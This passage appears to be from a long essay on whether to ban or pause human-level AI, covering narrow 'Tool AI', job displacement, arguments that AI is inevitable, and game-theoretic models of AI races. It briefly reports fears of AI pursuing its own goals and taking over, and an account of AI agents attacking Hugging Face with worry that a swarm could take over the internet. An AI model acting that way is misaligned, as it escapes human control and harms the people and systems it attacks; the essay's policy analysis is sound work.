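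But the cap would not stay fine-grained. As algorithms improved, it would have to cover smaller and smaller groups of chips, and it would need a ban on research to support it. A ban lasting a few years could therefore meet Kurzweil's standard, but one lasting decades would probably come to resemble the broad relinquishment he rejected.

The usual reply to the point about entanglement is that people could keep narrow AI. Aguirre gives the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute OpenAI used for its model GPT-4. He calls the kind of AI he would keep "Tool AI". Such a tool may be autonomous, general or highly intelligent, and with care it may be two of these, but not all three. The draft treaty exempts self-driving cars and other specific applications. Roll Call reports that Casar was excited about the medical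 breakthroughs AI might bring.

Aguirre thinks such tools would give people almost everything they want from AI, although he accepts that some cures would take longer. AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape, but scientists still have to work out which protein matters in a disease and test a drug on patients. A general, autonomous system might do much of that work faster, but it is hard to know how much time or how many lives that would save.

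The line between tools and forbidden AI is also less clear than it looks. Aguirre acknowledges that developers who push hard on one of the three properties tend to increase the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. He also notes that driving sounds like a narrow task but turned out to require broad knowledge of the world. So Kurzweil's objection still has some force, because the most useful tools will often be closest to the line. It gives us good reason to expect significant losses from a ban, but it doesn't show that we would lose anything like as much as we would by giving up AI altogether.

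### AI that obeys its owner can still displace people

Scher and colleagues write that their draft treaty calls for a halt mainly because AI might pursue its own goals and take over. They mention unemployment as one of several other problems that a halt would ease. Someone worried mainly about displacement needs a broader ban, because an AI that does exactly what its owner wants can still take everyone else's job.

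An accounting firm with ten accountants could adopt a tool of the kind Aguirre would allow, which never acts without instructions and whose output is always checked by a person. If one accountant with this tool can do the work of ten, the firm can dismiss the other nine unless it finds more customers. None of the proposals with a threshold would necessarily forbid the tool. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages could collapse before machines could do everything, so a ban that began at human level might come too late to prevent the collapse.

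A ban on training new models would also leave the existing ones in use. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that if nobody ever trained anything bigger than GPT-4 and its contemporaries, those models would be enough for 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". Aguirre uses the quote to reassure readers that a ban would do little economic harm, but an accountant could take it as a sign that decades of automation may be coming even if the ban succeeds.

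Sanders had proposed something broader in March 2026. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. Its supporting summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes Musk's prediction that AI and robots will replace all jobs, and a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar workers within one to five years. Data centres can also run software for cancer research, so this moratorium would restrict far more than a ban on superintelligence would. Yet it might not save many jobs, since existing data centres would keep running.

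People who care most about humanity's place as the species that shapes the future can accept a narrower ban. An AI would probably need autonomy, generality and high intelligence to take over that role, and Aguirre targets that combination. Political displacement is harder to prevent this way. Drago and Laine feared a ruler who no longer needed the people, and such a ruler could manage with separate, narrow, perfectly obedient systems for policing, tax collection and censorship. A law against AI police would address that fear more directly than a limit on training. But such a law would restrict how people use AI, and anyone who thinks restrictions on use would be enough has given up the third premise of the case for a ban, that nothing milder would work.

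### When a ban would end

The Statement on Superintelligence sets two conditions for lifting its ban: broad agreement among scientists that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The first is vague about which scientists count and how many may dissent, though scientists have reached broad agreement on other disputed questions, such as whether people are warming the climate. Meeting the first condition also would not prevent displacement, because a safe and controllable AI could still put everyone out of work. The public would have to object to that under the second condition.

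Scher and colleagues suggest that the restrictions might end once researchers had spent years successfully solving the problems of making AI do what people intend. World leaders could add other requirements, such as a solution to unemployment. But researchers would have to do this work on weaker systems, since the treaty bans stronger ones, and Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in much more capable AI. A cautious government could therefore always say that the evidence was insufficient. The United States and China would also have to agree on any change in policy, so either could block a relaxation.

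Sanders and Casar's bill sets no condition for ending its "permanent" ban on superintelligence, so the ban would last unless a later Congress repealed it. Some of the bill's supporters seem to have a shorter period in mind. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, told reporters that a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future", according to Cappelletti. The pause on advanced AI would end once the new department was fully staffed and had written its rules, so a president who opposed the whole idea and refused to hire anyone would prolong the pause.

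Aguirre is more open to the possibility that people will one day choose to build human-level AI that they can control, or even decide that machines would run the world better. He objects to a few companies making that decision for everyone during a race. His ban therefore fits the objection from consent better than the view that humans must always remain in charge.

### Public opinion on a ban

The Future of Life Institute polled about 2,000 American adults shortly before it released the Statement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that 64% agreed with its position and 5% supported the status quo. The 64% combines people who thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proved safe and controllable with people who thought nobody should ever develop it, so it is weak evidence of support for a permanent ban. The institute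 also campaigns for the policy it asked about, so a repeat of the poll by a neutral group would be useful.

Most Americans in the Blue Rose survey also rejected a world run by superintelligent AI. But that question was about the future people wanted, and some who rejected that world may not want anyone imprisoned for building it.

Support for regulation is much higher. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. But "guardrails" could mean almost anything, and people can want safety rules for a technology without wanting to ban it.

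These polls suggest that most Americans would accept a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. They provide much weaker evidence that Americans would accept a ban on human-level AI to protect jobs, and no evidence that people in China or India would agree to one. Opinion could also change quickly if AI cured a common disease or put many voters out of work.

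## The claim that the technology is inevitable

Public support for a ban would count for little if someone were going to build human-level AI whatever the public wanted. Some people who build AI believe this, including the employee who told Teslo that permanent rule by a benevolent AI would be better than everyone dying. But someone who calls AI inevitable could be making any of three claims:

- Someone will build human-level AI eventually, as long as research continues.
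- It will arrive in roughly the form and order that people now expect, with AI agents that replace workers instead of tools that help them.
- Nobody can stop or delay it now.

Human-level AI could be certain to arrive one day and still be possible to postpone. Similarly, everyone dies eventually, but a patient with appendicitis should still have the operation. A temporary ban only has to postpone human-level AI, so it is futile only if nobody can delay the technology now. Most of the evidence for inevitability supports eventual arrival, which is at most an argument against a permanent ban.

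### Eventual arrival

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives the most careful argument for eventual arrival. His technological completion conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Applied to human-level AI, the argument has three premises:

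1. If development continues, people will obtain every important capability that technology could provide.
2. Development will continue.
3. Human-level AI is possible and would provide an important capability.

The last premise is hard to deny, because human brains already do all the cognitive work that human-level AI would have to do, and nobody has found a reason why only brains could do it. Bostrom explains the first premise by comparing research to pouring sand into a large box. The way people pour affects which corners fill early, but if they keep pouring, the sand eventually fills every corner.

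The conjecture gives no date, so it would be just as true if human-level AI arrived in 2828 as in 2028. It also does not imply that history had to happen as it did. Bostrom notes that someone could share his view of technology and still hold that, if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might have come at a different time or not at all.

He mentions two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of research to achieve. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continued. A lasting ban on human-level AI would be an example of the second. So nobody can use the conjecture to prove that a ban would fail, because to know that the conjecture is true, they would first have to know that such bans fail.

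Still, Bostrom's reasoning should worry supporters of a permanent ban. He expects people to obtain neglected capabilities anyway, either by an indirect route or because general progress makes the direct route take very little effort. The compute cap that stopped working after six years would fail in this way, without anyone breaking the law. A permanent ban would therefore need stricter enforcement as other technology improved. Bostrom adds that having a capability does not mean using it, so people could conceivably learn how to build human-level AI and still choose not to.

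Other writers have dropped Bostrom's conditions. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a history of such predictions, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the stronger view to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. In 1983 Vinge asserted that the Singularity was inevitable, although he said the technical process leading to it could not yet be predicted and was "not important". Kurzweil tried to explain the inevitability with a law of progress. He accepts that progress in any one technology eventually levels off, but he thinks a new technology then takes over, so overall progress keeps accelerating. He traces this acceleration back to the Big Bang and calls the Singularity our "destiny".

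A curve that has risen for a long time will probably keep rising for a while, but only if whatever drove it continues. Fisher and Severini recall the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 used the doubling rate of coal extraction to derive a "Law of Acceleration". He later predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Progress in AI since then arguably makes his date a lucky guess, since coal had very little to do with that progress.

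### Inventions that several people made at once

Another argument for inevitability is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such inventions and discoveries. Kevin Kelly (2010), a founding editor of Wired, quotes a passage about the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented independently. The passage goes from the fact that railways and electric motors already existed to the question, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" Robert Merton, another sociologist, argued in 1961 that independent multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once needed a special explanation.

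The best-known recent version of the argument is *The future of AI is already written* (2025), by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. They point out that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone design on the same day in 1876. Barnett and his cofounders also estimate that enough compute to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it.

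These are good reasons to think that no single inventor is essential. If Bell had died in 1875, people would still have had telephones at about the same time. But a ban would affect everyone trying to build the technology, and a simple calculation shows how different that is.

Suppose ten teams are working on an invention, and each has a 20% chance of succeeding in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If one team gives up, the chance falls only to 87%. Now suppose a ban takes away money and equipment and cuts every team's chance to 1% a year. The chance that at least one succeeds within a year falls to about 10%, and the average wait rises from roughly one year to ten. If one team escapes the ban completely, the average wait is still nearly four years. If five escape, it is only about a year and a half.

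The numbers are invented, but they show that a ban can work even when several teams would otherwise make the same discovery at about the same time. Its effect depends on how many teams it reaches and how much it hinders them. Bell and Gray both hoped for a patent, and neither risked prison for building a telephone, so their race to the patent office is not evidence of what inventors would do under a ban.

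If anything, simultaneous discovery suggests that inventions depend more on shared conditions than on particular people, and governments can change some of those conditions. For GPT-4, Barnett and colleagues identify the condition as compute, which both Aguirre's proposal and the draft treaty would limit. The evidence is also incomplete, because a list of things that people invented twice cannot include anything they could have invented but didn't.

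### Whether the route is fixed

Barnett and colleagues make a much bolder claim than Bostrom. They think humanity will develop technologies "in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", whatever anyone chooses. This is a strong form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The opposite view is that technology is path-dependent. The innovation writer Matt Clancy explains strong path dependence as meaning that where people start strongly affects where they end up.

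Barnett and colleagues argue that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and they cite the Aztecs as evidence. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, Aztec civilisation had been separate from his own for more than 10,000 years, yet both civilisations had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies.

Luke Drago, co-author of *The Intelligence Curse*, replied three weeks later in *Technocalvinism*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute. He compares their view to John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. He answers the Aztec example with the wheel, which the Aztecs put on toys but did not use for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He also mentions a Greek machine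 from the second century BC that tracked the movements of the heavens. Nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century.

A determinist could reply that wheeled transport and complicated gears eventually reached everyone. Drago calls this unfalsifiable, because a determinist can always say that a missing technology is merely late. A simpler answer is that a temporary ban only needs to delay the technology. Its supporters should not expect a delay as long as fifteen centuries, because there are far more engineers today and they learn of one another's work within hours.

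Drago's best example of people changing the order of invention is solar power. Governments and investors supported it while it was still more expensive than fossil fuels, and its price fell as manufacturers made more of it. But Barnett and colleagues had already allowed for cases like this. They think an energy source such as nuclear power is easy to restrict because other sources do the same job at about the same price. Solar power therefore supports Drago's argument only if people can find a substitute for human-level AI that is nearly as useful.

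He suggests a personal AI that learns from a single user and acts only for that user, cheap models that small groups can run on their own computers, and powerful narrow systems similar to AlphaFold. He argues that tools that help workers may also improve faster at first, because they have more customers and their makers get more feedback. But he expects this advantage to shrink if automation leaves fewer people with money to spend, so he thinks the tools have to come soon.

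Barnett and colleagues reply in advance that a person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, whereas a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They seem right about what employers would eventually prefer to buy. Drago admits that he cannot guarantee his alternatives would be competitive, and his own company is developing the personal AI he recommends. He gives reason to doubt that the order of invention is fixed, but he has not shown that a substitute for human-level AI could win in an open market. If it could not, people who wanted only the substitute would need a law against human-level AI.

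### Selection by competition

Even if the early steps vary, competition might eventually force everyone onto the same route. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, set out a theory of this kind in 2015 and called it military-economic adaptationism. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Countries and companies compete for power and wealth.
2. Those that adopt more effective technology tend to grow, and the others lose ground or copy them.
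3. Over time, effective technology therefore spreads, whether or not anyone wanted the results.

Butler's treatise on machines already contained the idea that competition drives technology. Dafoe improves on it by specifying the scales at which it applies. Technology seems to follow competition closely across continents and centuries, but people's decisions matter much more inside one organisation over a few years. A ban lasting ten or twenty years falls somewhere between these scales.

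Selection also works only if some competitors adopt the technology while others abstain. If all of them follow the same rule, none falls behind. Whether they would follow it depends on how much they trust and can check one another, which cannot be determined from the theory alone. Competition also does not favour a technology that ruins whoever adopts it. A country whose AI took control away from its government would have gained no advantage, although it might discover this too late.

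Barnett and colleagues rely on the same mechanism when they say that nobody can forgo technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", such as nuclear weapons. They do not count human cloning as a serious exception, because any competitive advantage from it would take decades or centuries to appear. Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because if people give up a technology, a determinist can conclude that its advantages were not overwhelming.

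The objection is fair when someone judges the advantage afterwards, but we can estimate the advantage of human-level AI beforehand. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation after 20 years, output eventually grows at 18% a year, compared with about 2% when automation proceeds slowly. If two economies started out equal and grew at those rates, one would be more than four times as large as the other after ten years. If the simulation is even roughly right, human-level AI clearly passes Barnett and colleagues' test, and the temptation to break any ban would be enormous.

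But they do not claim that nobody can delay it. They write that barriers "will only delay the inevitable" and that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". They argue against delay because they think full automation would bring abundance and medical cures to billions of people. Those lost benefits have to be weighed against the risks of going ahead, and calling the technology inevitable does not strengthen the case against delay.

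Their essay ends by inviting software engineers who want to "help accelerate the inevitable" to apply for a job. Drago thinks this undermines their claim, and compares them to Marx, who called the revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to start it. An inevitable event can still be hastened, as when doctors induce a birth, so the invitation does not strictly contradict the claim. But if hiring engineers can bring human-level AI forward, losing them can delay it. Drago notes that Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher a billion dollars and added half a billion after he refused, which a company would not do if his work made no difference to the timing.

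### Other replies to Mechanize

Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's inability to act together as permanent. He agrees that humanity is not very coordinated now, but he thinks it is becoming more so, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose which technologies to develop. This is a good reply to the claim that humanity will never be able to make that choice, but it is less helpful for the next few years, particularly if AI weakens the institutions through which people coordinate, as he and his co-authors feared.

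*Human agency at stake* concedes more. Drawing on Adam Smith, David Ricardo and Marx, it accepts that material needs largely dictate the order in which people discover technologies. But it denies that this removes human agency, because people who understand the laws of this development can use them to their own advantage. On this view, someone who thinks automation is inevitable can still fight over who owns the machines.

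Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley". The comparison suits their argument poorly, since people have dammed and diverted rivers for thousands of years. A dam leaves the river in place but lets people control when and where the water flows. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller, also a technological determinist, rejects their optimism about the outcome. Like Drago and Laine, he doubts that people would live well under governments that no longer needed their work.

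Barnett, who made the forecast about wages below subsistence, expressed a similar worry earlier in 2025. In a passage that Drago quotes, he wrote that people might also lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. The company answers that rich countries already redistribute income on a huge scale, even though the rich would prefer them not to. But those countries still need workers, and full automation would end that need. So even if the technology were inevitable, that would not show that its results would be good.

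### Sutton's argument for succession

Richard Sutton, the AI researcher who favours succession, thinks that people will inevitably lose their place at the top. He gave a four-step argument for this in a 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
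3. They will not stop at human level, but will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will acquire resources and power.

He concludes that either AI or AI-augmented people will succeed ordinary humans. This is a little weaker than it sounds, because someone who hoped to merge with machines could welcome it.

There is no world government now, but the argument holds only if that remains true for as long as the research takes. A ban also doesn't require a world government. The United States and China could disagree about nearly everything else and still agree not to build human-level AI, and few other countries could train the most advanced AI soon. Sutton's expectation that researchers will one day understand intelligence is plausible, but it is another claim about what will happen eventually. His expectation that they will continue past human level assumes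 that nobody will stop them, which is the point in dispute.

It is reasonable to expect a much more intelligent party to gain power over a less intelligent one, but with superintelligence this is a serious danger, not a certainty. Chimpanzees are stronger than people and have no say in what happens to their forests. Among humans, though, the cleverest people often work for somebody else. Whether a superintelligence would end up in charge depends on whether its makers could give it goals that kept it working for them, and on how much they came to rely on it.

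In the abstract of a talk called *The future of AI*, Sutton urges people to avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and to prefer decentralised cooperation. There may be good reasons for this, but following his advice would make a ban harder to enforce. On his account, then, succession is inevitable partly because of an arrangement he recommends. In the same abstract he calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says that people who see it this way should embrace it with courage and pride. But people also need courage to face something terrible, so this gives no reason to think succession would be good.

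### Forecasts that help to fulfil themselves

A belief that nobody can stop a technology may be false at first and become true because enough people hold it. Suppose 60 of the 100 members of a parliament want to ban human-level AI, but none of them will vote for a bill they expect to fail. If experts convince all 60 that nobody can stop AI, the bill gets no votes and the experts turn out to be right, even though most of the parliament wanted a ban.

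Moore's law is a forecast that people helped to fulfil. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later cofounded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Chipmakers kept roughly to that pace for decades. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that they did so partly because they believed in the forecast. Each company expected its competitors to keep to that pace, so it planned its own research and products to match. Belief alone was not enough, since aircraft makers could not have doubled the speed of airliners every two years just by agreeing to expect it. But physics allowed chips to improve at a range of rates, and the forecast helped to determine the actual rate.

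Forecasts about AI may help bring about what they predict. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) draws on research showing that promises about a technology attract investment, talent and legitimacy, which then make the promises easier to keep. The paper compares two essays from autumn 2024, one by Altman and one by Amodei. Although their companies compete and they have good reasons to sound different, Barkett finds that both present AGI as the next stage in a historical progression, which leaves little room for a future in which people develop it more slowly or not at all. The paper is a close reading of two texts, and it does not measure whether readers became more resigned or more willing to invest.

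Fisher and Severini also suggest that people who think AGI is certain to transform the world feel pressure to build it first. Taylor Dotson (2015) treats the belief that a technology is unavoidable as an obstacle to democratic control over it. Both effects are plausible, but such predictions can also lead people to try to prevent the predicted outcome. When Sanders proposed to stop the construction of data centres, the summary of his bill supported the proposal by quoting Musk's prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs.

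### How people respond to what seems settled

Psychologists have tested whether people come to like things that they think they cannot change. In an experiment that Kristin Laurin and two colleagues published in 2012, participants read about a plan to lower speed limits in cities. Those who read that the lower limits would definitely take effect became more favourable to the plan than a comparison group. Those who read that there was a small chance the limits would not take effect became less favourable than the comparison group.

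If people react to AI in the same way, calling it inevitable might lead them to accept it, while calling it very likely might provoke them to resist. But a slower trip to work matters much less than losing a job, and people may not rationalise a threat to their livelihood so readily.

Laurin followed this up in 2018 with three field studies comparing people's attitudes just before and just after a change took effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably once it was in force. People in Ontario rationalised new restrictions on smoking, and Americans rationalised Donald Trump's presidency more after his inauguration than in the days before it. In all three cases people had known for some time that the change was coming, yet their attitudes still shifted when it took effect. This suggests that a forecast alone has less effect than the change itself.

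Two of the three changes that people rationalised were bans. This suggests that if a government prohibited human-level AI and the prohibition looked permanent, many people who had opposed it might soon find reasons to approve. Opponents of a ban tend to overlook this possibility.

### Inevitability in the US Senate

Rachel Leach looked for these beliefs among lawmakers in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyses six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages of one to six lines into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that its development by American companies protects American values.

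William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, told the senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of calls for a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush. Two of the three witnesses at that hearing, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter asking for such a pause.

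Leach concludes that the logic of inevitability affected how senators saw their own job. The quotations show that senators held the belief, but not where they got it. Booker made his remark at the first hearing and Dally made his at the third, so Booker cannot have got the belief from him. Leach also counts Bengio and Marcus partly as industry witnesses, though both are better known for criticising the industry's plans. Despite his doubts about a pause, Blumenthal later joined Hawley in proposing a law that would require tests of advanced AI. Evidently, someone can believe that nobody will stop a technology and still try to regulate it, although the belief may have kept senators from considering stronger measures.

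Leach also notices a contradiction in the testimony of industry witnesses, who described AI as unstoppable yet warned that anything beyond light regulation would hold it back. If regulation can hold AI back, then governments can delay it, and inevitability is no objection to a temporary ban. The witnesses could resolve the contradiction by saying that American rules would slow only American companies while foreign ones carried on. But that is an objection to the United States stopping alone, and it would not apply to a ban that also bound foreign companies.

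## Whether it helps to stop if others carry on

Companies and countries can both object to stopping alone. An American company can point to its American rivals, and the United States can point to China. The objection rests on three claims:

1. If one builder stops, a rival will build human-level AI almost as soon.
2. The rival's AI will be at least as dangerous.
3. Losing to the rival is worse than beating it.

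If all three are true, a builder who stops only lets a worse builder win. Every builder could reason this way, and then they would all build something that each would have preferred nobody to build.

### A race between two builders

Suppose two builders are each deciding whether to build human-level AI. Winning is worth 10 to a builder, losing to the rival is worth −10, and a disaster is worth −100 to both. If both stop, each gets 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The probability of disaster is r if both build and s if only one does. We can expect s to be lower than r, because a builder without a rival can take its time.

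On average, a builder then gets:

- −100r if both race, because the chances of winning and losing cancel out
- −10 − 90s if it stops and its rival builds
- 10 − 110s if it builds and its rival stops
- 0 if both stop

Suppose s is 0.10. A builder whose rival will build gets −19 by stopping and −100r by racing, so it does better to stop if r is above 0.19. If both have stopped, a builder who breaks the halt gets −1, so it has no reason to. A builder gains by breaking a halt only if s is below 1/11, or about 9%.

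Different estimates of the two risks produce different games:

| Game | r | s | Both race | Stop alone | Build alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5% | 2% | −5 | −11.8 | 7.8 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| Stag hunt | 15% | 10% | −15 | −19 | −1 | Do the same as the rival |
| Chicken | 20% | 5% | −20 | −14.5 | 4.5 | Do the opposite of the rival |
| No dilemma | 30% | 10% | −30 | −19 | −1 | Stop, whatever the rival does |

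In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners both confess, although both would get shorter sentences if neither did. Builders in this position would both benefit from an agreement to stop, but each would gain by breaking it, so the agreement needs inspections and penalties. In a stag hunt, the hunters catch the stag only if they all stay at their posts, and each will run after a hare if he doubts the others. Builders in this position are each happy to stop if the other does, so they mainly need reassurance. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

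The risk from a single builder determines whether a mutual halt would last. Stopping alone is worthwhile only if racing adds enough risk, which is about ten percentage points with these payoffs.

If stopping changes only who wins, racing adds no risk, and r equals s. Stopping alone is then a mistake however dangerous the technology is. At a 90% risk of disaster, for example, a builder gets −90 by racing and −91 by stopping. But at any risk above 9%, the same builder would have no reason to break a mutual halt. So the objection can justify refusing to stop first, but not refusing a mutual halt when the risk is above 9%.

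Each builder acts on its own estimate of the risk, so a halt holds only if even the most optimistic builder wants to keep it. If one builder thinks a lone builder runs a 20% risk and the other thinks 1%, the second will want to break the halt. The first may expect this and never agree to one.

The threshold for r also depends on the payoffs. An American who thinks a Chinese victory would be half as bad as a disaster would put losing at −50. With s still at 0.10, that person should keep racing until r reaches about 44%. But fear of losing is no reason to break a mutual halt, because neither side loses while both keep to it.

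Winning may also be worth less than people assume. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common belief among American policymakers that whoever first reaches something resembling AGI wins. But if the runner-up catches up a year later, winning might be worth only 2 and losing −2. Breaking a halt would then be worthwhile only if the risk was below about 2%.

The game is too optimistic about displacement because it assumes that a disaster hurts the builder as much as anyone. Extinction would, but mass unemployment might not hurt the owners of an AI company much. If the builder lost only 10 in the disaster, it would gain by breaking a halt until the risk reached 50%. We should therefore expect companies to hold back much more readily for fear of losing control of AI than for fear of putting people out of work.

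### Grace's analysis of races

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, uses similar games to question whether AI is an arms race. In her model of an ordinary arms race, weapons cost one unit, and whoever has more of them takes the other side's ten units. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does. She then changes the rules so that everyone loses everything if anyone builds. In this "suicide race", a rival's plans are no reason to build, because there is nothing to win.

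In her intermediate case, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything. A side that builds alone then gets −1 on average, which is worse than the 0 it gets if neither side builds. But if the other side is building, a side gets −6 by also building and −10 by abstaining. The best choice is therefore to do whatever the other side does, as in a stag hunt.

Grace cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5–10%. In the two-builder game, breaking a halt no longer benefits a builder once that chance reaches about 9%. The payoffs in that game are invented, so the overlap with the survey means little, but it shows how easily well-informed people could disagree about which game they are in.

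She also built a model in which builders divide their effort between making AI more capable and making it safe. In one example, AI built without any safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking the world into a mediocre future. Your rival puts all its effort into capability and is somewhat more likely than you to misuse a victory. In her model you should still put all your effort into safety, even though this reduces your chance of winning from 50% to zero. Half of your safety work carries over to the rival, and making the rival's AI safer is worth more than an even chance of winning yourself.

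Grace says her models are probably not very good and that the results are sensitive to many of the numbers, but she points out an option the objection leaves out. A company that leaves the race can keep its staff working on research to reduce the risk from the remaining builder. In the two-builder game, if this work halved that risk from 10% to 5%, stopping alone would become worthwhile at an r of 14.5% instead of 19%. The benefit depends on the rival using the research, which a builder in a hurry might not do.

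### "Somebody else would have"

Individual researchers make the same objection. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such excuses in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit takes one person's bowl of a hundred beans. Later, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but now each bandit can say that nobody would notice what he took. Glover replies that tiny harms still count and have to be added up, so a bandit who takes one bean from each of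 a hundred bowls has still taken one person's lunch.

This doesn't completely answer Hinton. A bandit who stays at home normally leaves a hundred beans in the bowls, but if another bandit is waiting to take his place, the villagers eat no more than if he had gone. When the replacement is immediate and identical, someone who refuses may avoid taking part in the harm but help nobody. Glover thought that people who use the excuse that someone else would do it tend to overlook side effects, such as the example they set for others.

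Researchers who stop are rarely replaced immediately. Hinton kept working on neural networks through decades when most of the field had given up on them, so without him the technology might have arrived some years later. Even a short delay could matter. If each extra year of preparation lowered the risk of AI killing all 8.3 billion people by one percentage point, one day of delay would save about 227,000 lives on average. About 164,000 people die each day, so even if AI would have prevented all of those deaths, delaying human-level AI by a day would save about 63,000 lives on balance.

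If a year of preparation lowered the risk by only half a percentage point, a day's delay could cause more deaths than it prevented. Either way, the researcher would have made a difference. People who use the excuse that stopping makes no difference are in effect claiming that delay has little value, and they should defend that claim.

The argument that others would carry on also works for only one person at a time. One researcher who resigns is easy to replace, but few people have the skills for this work, so companies would struggle to replace a fifth of them if they all resigned together. A researcher might object that the careful ones would leave first. That would do harm if careful people make AI safer from inside the companies, though Grace suspects that people overrate having someone who shares their values present when decisions are made.

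### Amodei's change of position

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepted the objection almost completely. He called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". The method for building powerful AI is so simple, he argued, that if one company didn't build it, others would do so "nearly as fast". If every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he didn't see how anyone could persuade them not to. He said much stronger action might be justified one day, but only with stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

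But even in January he thought some slowing was possible, as long as the other side could not catch up. His plan was for democracies to deny their rivals advanced chips, gain a lead of a few years, and use some of that time to build more carefully.

By June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 12 September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

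He had also changed his mind about the value of extra time. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models are worth studying, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

In the terms of the game, he raised his estimate of the risk from racing and of how much a slower pace would reduce it. He did not decide that rivals would stop if Anthropic did. A builder can reasonably change course for those reasons without learning anything new about its rivals' intentions. So January's "fundamentally untenable" looks more like a judgement about the evidence at the time than a fact about technology.

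Amodei still opposes a general pause. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed a law requiring risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators inside the companies. The law would also impose a speed limit. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe this limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one.

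If a company took four months to build each generation of models and could do nothing useful during each 90-day wait, six generations would take about three and a half years instead of two. The added year and a half would be roughly the extra time he wanted. The real delay would probably be shorter, because the company could keep working on the next model with its staff and its older models.

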